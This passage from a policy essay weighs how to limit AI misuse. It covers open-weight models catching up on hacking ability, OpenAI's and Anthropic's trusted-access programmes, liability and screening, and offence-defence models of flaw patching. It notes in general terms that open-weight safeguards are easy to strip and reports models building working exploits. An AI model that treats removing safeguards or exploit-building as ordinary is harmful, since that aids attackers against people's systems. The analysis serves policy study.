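For someone running an open-weight model, *c* is little more than the price of computing, because the model's safeguards are easy to remove or leave out. Some models rarely refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

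Whether such a model is a good substitute depends on how capable it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests included 70 short tasks, each requiring particular hacking skills, and attacks on simulated networks. One simulation requires a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. It got as far on the simulated company network as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

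The networks had no defenders watching for an intruder, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. They were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

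Estimates from later in the year are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months before. The gap in general ability is smaller, at four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how far two open-weight models were behind the best closed models on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind.

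An attacker cannot tell from a lag in months whether a model is good enough for a particular crime. Language models have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years, so for phishing the lag hardly matters. Some demanding attacks are now possible too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with a similar plan could have used the same model and avoided the safeguards on closed models.

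The fourth premise is therefore true, but its importance varies by task. If a capable open-weight model exists for a task, safeguards on closed models mostly stop people who are careless, unskilled or unaware of the alternative. If none exists yet, the safeguards can also stop people who know exactly what they want. Data filtering is a partial exception, because it can leave a gap in an open-weight model's knowledge that affects everyone who downloads the model until somebody fills it.

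### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk to society that the release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose criminals with today's open-weight models do $100 million of damage a year, and a slightly better model would raise this to $105 million. The marginal risk of the new model would be $5 million a year, and its benefits to researchers and small companies might easily justify that.

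A company that stops its model from writing phishing emails probably prevents very little phishing, because it stops only what criminals could not have done as well by other means. It prevents much more when it blocks help that no other model can give.

Looking at one release at a time can hide a large change, though. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even when each seems acceptable. If ten successive releases each raise annual damage by 5%, it grows from $100 million to about $163 million. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little to what was already available.

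Estimating marginal risk also requires knowing what would have happened without the release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders the question after a wave of critical software flaws became public in October 2026. He mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that the industry's long history of hacks makes it a poor place to look for new harm. Any attempt to blame an attack on a particular model has the same problem, because investigators may know that the attackers used AI but not whether an older model would have been enough.

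### What a delay of a few months is worth

If open-weight models soon catch up, the safeguards on a leading model mainly delay misuse, and some people conclude that there is little point in having them. Uren (2026) wrote *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning. He thinks the agencies no longer believe that AI's powerful hacking abilities can be limited to benign users. If they are right, who may use Mythos will matter only briefly.

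AISI interprets the same trend differently, describing the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. How useful that time is depends on what defenders can do with it.

Suppose a new model can exploit a set of software flaws that defenders will repair at a steady pace over ten months, and that attackers with the model would do $10 million of damage a month with every flaw open and proportionally less as flaws are repaired. If attackers get the model on the first day, monthly damage falls steadily to zero over ten months, for a total of ½ × 10 × $10 million, or $50 million. If safeguards delay them for six months, defenders will have already repaired 60% of the flaws. Monthly damage then starts at $4 million and falls to zero over four months, for a total of ½ × 4 × $4 million, or $8 million.

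In general, if repairs take *T* months and safeguards delay the attackers by *L* months, the remaining share of the damage is (1 − L/T)². In the example, a three-month delay leaves 49% of the damage and a six-month delay leaves 16%, so the first months of delay prevent the most. The calculation assumes that defenders start at once and that users install the repairs. If defenders do nothing until the attacks begin, the delay only postpones the full $50 million in damage.

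A temporary lead can also have a lasting effect if each new generation of models renews it. Lyptus Research estimates, according to The Decoder, that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months. While both figures hold, an attacker who has only open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. Each ability becomes available to everyone after a few months, but by then the best closed models have improved again.

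Restricting attackers to older models gives less protection once those models are good enough to cause a catastrophe. Defenders can repair a software flaw before attackers learn to exploit it, but they cannot prepare in the same way for a pathogen that nobody has made yet. They may not know which disease to prepare for, and a vaccine could take more than six months to develop and distribute. If an open-weight model could guide an untrained person through making such a pathogen, that help would remain available to every later attacker, because the developer could not recall the weights. Safeguards on closed models would have postponed that danger by only a few months. Preventing it by technical means would depend on keeping the dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models before release, which researchers have shown to work only in small models and only to a limited extent.

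## Access checks, law and defences outside the model

Society can also try to stop misuse at points that an AI company's safeguards do not cover. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" with three stages. Someone first acquires the capabilities they need, which may include things other than AI, such as laboratory materials. They then use these capabilities, and the harm reaches its victims by some route, such as an email inbox. Afterwards, other people respond, for example by prosecuting the offender. If technical fixes alone cannot prevent misuse, measures at these other points might prevent much of what remains.

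### How companies decide who is a defender

Under trusted access, a company gives a more capable or less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the firm Persona processes (Willison, 2026). In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. By September the programme had become part of a product called Daybreak, with 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

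OpenAI now offers two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red covers more aggressive testing, and only organisations can apply. Its members can use specialised cyber models, although GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

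Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April through Project Glasswing. In June it added 150 more, for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In October it opened applications to security professionals generally, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), while its public models still blocked most cybersecurity work. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists three tiers.

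| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

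A small penetration-testing firm with no formal accreditation that wants Red Team Access must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, advertises testing services and employs at least two certified testers. It also needs a recent contract, test report or client reference, and must attest to security measures that include background checks. If Anthropic approves the firm, an administrator assigns the access to particular staff, and the safeguards on their requests become less strict. Anthropic normally keeps the firm's data to monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

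Software can do part of the access checks, such as matching a face to a passport or looking up a business in a register. But these checks establish who the applicants are, and Anthropic also needs to know what they will do. A firm with excellent credentials may employ someone who sells an exploit to criminals, while an honest, self-taught researcher may have no certificates. In-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic has to take their word for much of this.

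OpenAI deals with the same problem partly through contracts. The terms in *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its application form, make customers responsible for everything that happens under their approved credentials. If a customer breaks the terms and someone else suffers a loss, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. That gives a bank a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it would hardly worry a criminal who applied through a shell company. OpenAI concedes on the form that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

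The two companies also seem to disagree about whom to trust. One of Anthropic's listed reasons for refusing an applicant is the risk that capabilities will be passed on or repurposed, which it considers higher when an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI, however, names defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. A company that finds flaws in phones for the police might be helping to catch murderers or to spy on journalists, depending on which police force it serves. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, which requires judging the country's politics as well as the applicant.

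OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It hoped to use objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. Identity is a fairly objective criterion, but an applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem is not. OpenAI's staff or software must still decide how much that ability counts.

Even so, vetting gives a provider better evidence than a user's typed claim to have permission, because a false identity with a convincing business history takes time and money to create.

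### Who is left out, and who chooses

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 early participants in Trusted Access. Eight are large banks or investment firms, and nine are technology and security companies. OpenAI had a reasonable case for starting with organisations that protect millions of customers, but the list included no hospitals or water utilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that many smaller hospitals, school districts and utilities lack the capacity to run such models themselves.

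Some of the conditions of access also favour well-resourced applicants. From 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login protection. This is sensible, because otherwise anyone who stole an approved user's password would get the same access, but the utilities with the weakest security may find it hardest to comply. According to StateScoop, Anthropic has a programme for local governments, separate from Project Glasswing, that offers credits for its publicly available models.

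Both companies hope to reach small organisations through intermediaries, such as firms that manage other companies' security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can direct the model. In products from Anthropic's partners, Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a specific result, such as a suggested repair. This removes many opportunities for misuse, but if a customer could submit a copy of someone else's open-source program, a list of its flaws would still be useful for an attack.

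TechInformed points out that relying on intermediaries also shifts the risk of poor oversight onto them. Security firms often manage their customers' computers with remote-access tools, which attackers also like to use. In a 2026 report by the security company Guardz, abuse of these tools accounted for 26% of the threats detected on customers' devices. An attacker who takes over one intermediary may be able to reach all of its customers.

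Another objection is that private companies should not have this much power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to the best models as a new source of competitive advantage among security firms. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it chose well.

Giving the decision to a government would make it more accountable, at least to that government's voters, but foreign defenders would have little say. On 12 June the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic paused access for everyone in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). When it later restored Mythos 5 with the government's approval,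 it began with a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access.

### Defences where the harm would occur

Other defences require no judgement about who should have access to a model. A spam filter, for example, may stop a phishing email before it reaches the recipient's inbox. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering.

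An email filter's checks on the sender's address and the links work equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the email. But AI weakens the check for repeated text, because a model can easily write a different message to each victim.

Even if a scam email reaches its target, a bank may be able to stop the payment. British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if the names differ. A fraudster with a perfect clone of a relative's voice still needs an account to receive the money. The check fails if the fraudster persuades the victim to ignore the warning, or has recruited an accomplice whose name matches.

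Screening can also stop someone from getting the materials for a biological weapon. Many companies that make DNA to order check each requested sequence against those of dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. Anderljung and Hazell recommend similar screening for chemical orders, and think such controls probably matter more than restrictions on AI. A supplier that refuses to make part of a dangerous virus stops the customer whether or not they had help from AI.

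But customers can look for a supplier that does not screen, and AI can help disguise an order. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then improved it, though it still missed some of the redesigned toxins.

Defences that rely on detecting AI are likely to become outdated sooner. In 2019 a student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on health insurance in Idaho. The US government later added puzzles to its federal comments website to keep programs out, but these become less useful as AI gets better at solving them. Anderljung and Hazell also mention an OpenAI tool that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A bank that compares names on accounts avoids this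 problem because it does not need to know whether AI was involved.

Somebody also has to pay for these defences. Email companies have a commercial reason to filter spam, since users would leave a service full of it. A DNA supplier has less reason to screen orders, because it bears the cost and may lose business to less careful rivals, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have caught a disease made using its DNA.

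Small utilities often cannot afford much protection. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes a $10 million programme of free tools and training for up to 500 utilities, an average of $20,000 each if every place is filled. Utilities with annual revenue below $100 million qualify, and the organisers estimate that 97% of utilities do. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access and other support for defenders with few resources, and wants them to use it within about six months. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) describes a six-month federal pilot that connects rural hospitals in the state with free services from industry.

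These programmes may fix many urgent weaknesses, but utilities will need protection for as long as they use computers. The founder of a project that raises charitable grants to protect rural water systems said the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

### Criminal penalties, liability and duties to report

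Criminal law applies to misuse whatever tools the offender used. In the United States, breaking into a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison. The law often punishes attempts too, so police can act before anyone suffers harm.

How well the threat of punishment deters people depends on their chance of being caught. If one offender in 200 receives a ten-year sentence and the rest go free, the average punishment is about 18 days. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of arrest deters people more than a longer sentence does. AI companies can raise that chance by keeping records that let police with a warrant trace an output to an account, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest. Monitoring can therefore reduce misuse even when it does not block a harmful request.

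Civil liability can give companies a reason to prevent crimes that other people commit. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to crime. Suppose payment fraud costs a bank's customers $10 million a year. The customers could prevent it with checks that would take $15 million worth of their time. An AI company could stop its model from helping the fraudsters only by blocking all emails about payments, which would cost honest users $50 million. The bank could prevent the fraud most cheaply, with $2 million of software.

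Customers who bear the losses from fraud will reasonably do nothing, since prevention would cost them more than the fraud does, but a bank that has to refund them will buy software to prevent it. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in security. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost, so the bank that holds the criminal's account also has a reason to look for that account.

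Liability is less suitable for catastrophes. If a chatbot helped someone start an epidemic, the damage could far exceed its developer's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only part of the harm. It would also be hard to tell whether the developer or the DNA supplier could have prevented the epidemic more cheaply. Governments can instead impose duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

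California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish an account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the law has little bearing on ordinary fraud.

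The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to test their models against attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also cover open-weight models in that class, although their developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

Companies that rent out computing power could see some of this use. Anderljung and Hazell note that many probably already check customers against a US government list of restricted organisations, and suggest they could extend these checks to others who are likely to misuse AI. That might stop a criminal from renting computers to run a large open-weight model, but it would not affect someone who owned the computers.

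### When restricting a capability is worth the loss

Access checks and filters also prevent some good uses, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They propose estimating it by multiplying two ratios. The first compares the total harm from misuse, *M*, with the total value of legitimate use, *U*. The second compares the share of harm that a restriction prevents, *m*, with the share of value it destroys, *u*. In these symbols, their formula is

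(M / U) × (m / u) = mM / uU

The right-hand side is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a restriction does more good than harm if this ratio is above 1. Suppose a model's help with virology is worth $100 million a year to honest users and causes $200 million a year in expected harm. A filter that prevents half the harm and loses a fifth of the value scores 2 × 2.5, or 5, because each year it prevents $100 million of harm and loses $20 million of value.

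Now suppose help with writing emails is worth $1 billion and causes $50 million in harm through phishing. A filter that prevents a tenth of the harm and loses a twentieth of the value scores 0.05 × 2, or 0.1. It prevents $5 million of harm but loses $50 million of value, even though it affects a larger share of the misuse than of the legitimate use.

Trusted access can raise the score by reducing the value lost. If vetted virologists could recover three quarters of the value they lose to the filter, the loss would fall from $20 million to $5 million and the score would rise to 20, provided no attackers passed the vetting. The score falls when attackers can switch to an open-weight model, because the filter then prevents less harm. For rare catastrophes, nobody can estimate *M* with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them.

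Other things being equal, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act later in the Misuse Chain, because by then people know more about how someone has used a model's output. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that harm depends on context. Restrictions on a capability become more attractive when later defences are inadequate, the possible harm is large, or they can target misuse without affecting many honest users.

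Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a drug-discovery program that normally penalised molecules likely to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed this setting to see what would happen. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Protecting the public against unknown poisons would be very difficult, so Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting access to such programs and letting legitimate researchers apply for approval.

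For targeted phishing emails, they suggest instead that the provider log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them. Honest users lose some privacy but can still write emails.

### Anonymous users, foreign attackers and hostile states

Vetting and criminal law both depend on knowing who the offender is. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account to check, and someone who steals an approved user's credentials appears to be that user. Governments could require identification for every powerful model, but dissidents and abuse victims have good reasons to stay anonymous. The requirement would also be hard to enforce against people who already have the weights.

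Even an identified offender may live in a country that will not arrest them. After cyberattacks linked to Iran, more than 100 American water systems sought help from a new support centre between August and November 2026 (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). An attacker protected by Iran's government has little reason to fear an American prison. The United States can respond with sanctions or diplomatic pressure, but these take time and may not work.

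Defences at the point of harm don't depend on identifying anyone. A utility that disconnects its pumps from the internet is harder to attack, whether the attacker is in Tehran or the next town. This kind of work is therefore often the best protection against foreign states, but it is also what small utilities have the most trouble paying for.

A state that misuses AI against its own people is harder to restrain by any of these means. An interior ministry that wants a list of dissidents can approve its own access, order the phone company to hand over records, and change the law if a court objects. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments should keep malicious groups from using large computing clusters, but this assumes that the government is not itself malicious. Other countries can still try to limit what such a government can buy. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted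 exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly over the use of AI for surveillance and human rights abuses. Such controls may slow a government down, but it can compile a list of dissidents without the most advanced chips.

### Whether technical and social measures can be separated

Most of these measures combine technical and social controls. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A classifier may block a virologist's request on Fable, but once Anthropic has vetted the virologist, Mythos can answer it.

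Other defences also combine technology with human decisions or law. A DNA supplier's software automatically compares sequences against a list, but people have to decide which organisms belong on it. A bank's fraud detection is technical, but the bank may have bought it only because the law requires the bank to refund victims. Even Anthropic's classifiers apply rules that people wrote.

Because of this overlap, the claim that technical fixes alone cannot prevent misuse could be true almost by definition. If any measure that depends on a human decision counts as social, hardly any safeguard is purely technical.

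Measures against misuse differ in how much they depend on an institution continuing to do its job. If a DNA supplier stopped updating its list of dangerous sequences, its software would still catch the old ones but miss new threats. If Anthropic approved every applicant, its access controls would still work as designed but would no longer keep attackers out. By contrast, a repaired flaw in Firefox would stay repaired on every computer that had installed the update, even if Mozilla closed.

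## The argument for defending with aligned AI

When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, attackers keep whatever AI systems they had but have one less flaw to exploit. Several people have proposed making this kind of work the main response to misuse, and giving much of it to AI. In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that malicious people would not have better technology than everyone else, and that the result would be "my good AI against your bad AI".

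The argument can be set out as follows.

1. Malicious users will have capable AI systems.
2. Aligned AI systems can do the defensive work needed to match what those systems can do in attack.
3. Defenders will have good systems before attackers do, or more resources to use them with.
4. Defenders can put their defences in place before the attacks come.
5. People can trust the defensive systems and whoever owns them.

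Therefore, defenders can use aligned AI to keep the harm from misuse tolerably low.

The conclusion is about preventing misuse in practice, so a few successful attacks would not refute it. The first premise is the least controversial, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Whether the other four hold depends a good deal on the kind of attack.

### Different grounds for optimism

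LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and each breakthrough to spread quickly, so nobody gets far ahead. He said a hostile government's system for manipulating voters would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would treat its messages as spam. His version of the third premise assumes that most people are not malicious and would have equally good technology.

In *The Defender's Window*, published in August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that defenders had a few months to find and fix old weaknesses, because open-weight models were catching up with the ones that OpenAI gave only to trusted defenders. As an example, he asked OpenAI's software to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, although he thought many were probably harmless on their own. A hospital, though, could hardly let an agent change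 its settings that freely.

OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, likewise describes a "limited window" and asks governments to pay for the defence of essential services that cannot afford it. OpenAI sells the kind of tool it urges people to use, which is a reason to look for other evidence of the danger, though Brockman says competitors' tools would work as well.

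In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. He is less interested in who has the best AI. He wants defensive technologies to work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", so he prefers those that do not give more power to a central authority. Air filters and secure software are examples.

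*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" for the United States, alongside export controls and efforts to make AI models safe. Its models would learn what normal activity looks like and act on anything unusual. Banks already use such models to catch fraudulent payments, and Nouri would extend them to power grids and DNA laboratories. A model in a substation, for example, could detect a strange change in voltage before it damaged equipment. Like AI companies' classifiers, these systems would raise false alarms, since most unusual events are innocent, but they would have the advantage of monitoring the place where the harm would occur.

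The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that guaranteeing that one superintelligent system behaves well would not make people safe, because someone malicious or careless could build another. "Stable AI safety requires stable defense," he writes. He also thinks people can get useful defensive work out of AI systems they do not fully trust, which would weaken the fifth premise considerably.

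### How investment changes the offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack in a given field compared with how easy it is to defend. Military scholars often express it as a ratio of costs. If an army has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border. Invaders will go round it. If both countries then double their budgets, the wall can cover the whole border, and the invaders' extra money may achieve little.

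Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. Suppose a defender's systems contain *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random and independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. As long as neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*, the expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. Beyond that, the number falls because the defender has found most of the flaws. It is back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten.

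In this model, giving both sides an AI tool has the same effect as both working harder. If each side would have found one flaw without the tool, making them ten times as productive leaves the attacker with no flaws to exploit. But if each would have found half a flaw on average, the same tool raises the number the attacker can expect to exploit from about 0.5 to 2.5. So the same improvement in AI can help either side, depending on how thoroughly both were already searching. Greater resources help the defender. If the defender finds eight flaws and the attacker two, the attacker can expect to have only 0.4 left to exploit.

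The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use the same AI system, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably leave defenders with more, and more complex, products to protect.

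*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 analysis, suggests that defenders have already found most of the severe flaws in some programs. It estimates that Claude Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code that people had used the model to review. If so, no later model can find as many old flaws in that code. The analysis acknowledges that its estimate is a guess, and most of the world's software has not had such a review.

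*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours may not be very useful, because the goal is to move it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for policymakers, but the argument for defensive AI also needs a reason to think that defenders can move the balance far enough and soon enough.

### A race to find and patch a flaw

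A flaw stays dangerous until users have the repair, so defenders have to be quick as well as thorough. Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The number of days on which the attacker can use it is

exposure = defender's discovery time + patching time − attacker's discovery time

or zero if the result is negative. Patching time covers both writing the repair and getting it onto users' machines. The figures below are invented to show how the race works.

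| Situation | Defender finds the flaw | Patching takes | Attacker finds the flaw | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | Day 100 | 30 days | Day 120 | 10 days |
| AI makes both searches ten times faster | Day 10 | 30 days | Day 12 | 28 days |
| AI also makes patching ten times faster | Day 10 | 3 days | Day 12 | 1 day |
| AI speeds up both searches, but attackers get it 180 days late | Day 10 | 30 days | Day 120, without AI | 0 days |

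When AI speeds up both searches, the defender finds the flaw 90 days sooner but is still worse off, because its lead over the attacker shrinks from 20 days to 2 while patching still takes 30 days. Exposure in this example can never exceed those 30 days, however fast the two searches become. Faster patching would therefore help the defender more than an even faster search.

In 2026, researchers measured a lag of about 180 days in the hacking ability of open-weight models. A head start of 180 days removes the exposure completely here, and even 28 days would be enough. This is the strongest argument for Brockman's window, and for giving trusted defenders a model before anyone else.

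The head start helps defenders less if a model finds more flaws than they can repair before attackers get the same model. This may well happen, since repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. According to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, Anthropic found that a serious flaw typically took about two weeks to patch.

Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from a published repair, by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. Suppose writing the repair takes 10 of the 30 patching days, and waiting for users to install it takes the other 20. If attackers with AI can turn the published repair into a working attack in a day, the slowest users are exposed for 19 days, even if the attackers would never have found the flaw themselves. A head start in finding flaws doesn't protect these users, who need quicker installation or software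 released with fewer flaws.

### Organisations that do not keep up

Murphy and Stone argue that theories of the offence-defence balance have little bearing on most organisations, because they assume that defenders respond to danger by investing. Large technology companies do, but many other organisations run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

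This neglect has been fairly rational. Suppose a criminal could expect to make $2,000 by breaking into a small firm, but the attack would take $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time. The firm is safe even though its defences are poor. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its software hasn't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more on security only after an attack has hurt them.

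Public records suggest that attackers have left many opportunities unused. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* counts about 4,000 software flaws rated critical in 2025, about 17 times the roughly 240 that the US cybersecurity agency added that year to its list of flaws under active attack. The paper attributes this gap mainly to attackers' lack of time and predicts that AI will close it. Live break-ins, in which an intruder works through a victim's network, may remain a serious problem long after old software flaws have become scarce, according to the paper. Such break-ins could perhaps multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more.

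Some protection reaches small organisations without any effort from them. A firm that keeps its files on Google's servers benefits from Google's security team. But the same firm may also have a booking system that a former employee wrote fifteen years ago, which no AI company or large software maker will check. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for widely used software than for the many systems that only one organisation uses.

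Another problem is that some industrial controllers cannot accept updates, and others run so much important equipment that operators won't risk restarting them to install one. OpenAI's letter recommends other protections for these systems, which could include disconnecting them from the internet.

### Why pathogens are harder to defend against

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favours a well-funded defender because the software has a finite number of flaws and a repaired flaw stays closed. Defenders against pathogens have neither advantage. An attacker could alter a virus in far more ways than defenders could prepare for one by one, and identifying a virus does not provide a treatment. A head start in AI may not provide one either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable model for predicting protein structures that might not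 easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

Vaccines reach people more slowly than software patches do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that defensive research can be misused, so a project meant to help defenders may help attackers more.

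LeCun was not worried about this in 2024, because he thought a language model gave a would-be bioterrorist no more help than a search engine and a library would. Anthropic's assessments of Claude Fable 5 have made that view outdated.

A better reply is that some defences work against many pathogens at once. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, discusses a fictional scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He estimates that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could reduce the airborne spread of disease by a factor of 4. Tests that quickly told people they were infected could reduce it by a further factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could reduce spread by a factor of 18.

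If each person with a very contagious disease would normally infect 15 others, all three measures together would lower that to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. But this depends on how well each measure works. If cleaner air only halved transmission, the three measures would reduce it by a factor of 9, each person would infect about 1.7 others, and the disease would keep spreading. Buterin's figures are rough guesses, and he assumes that people install the equipment almost everywhere.

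These defences work against a wide range of pathogens, so nobody has to guess which one an attacker will choose. Most of them don't need AI to operate, and AI would help mainly by making them cheaper and quicker to build. Buterin agrees that many of his proposals would be unrealistic on a short timescale in today's world, but replies that a world with superhuman AI could build much faster.

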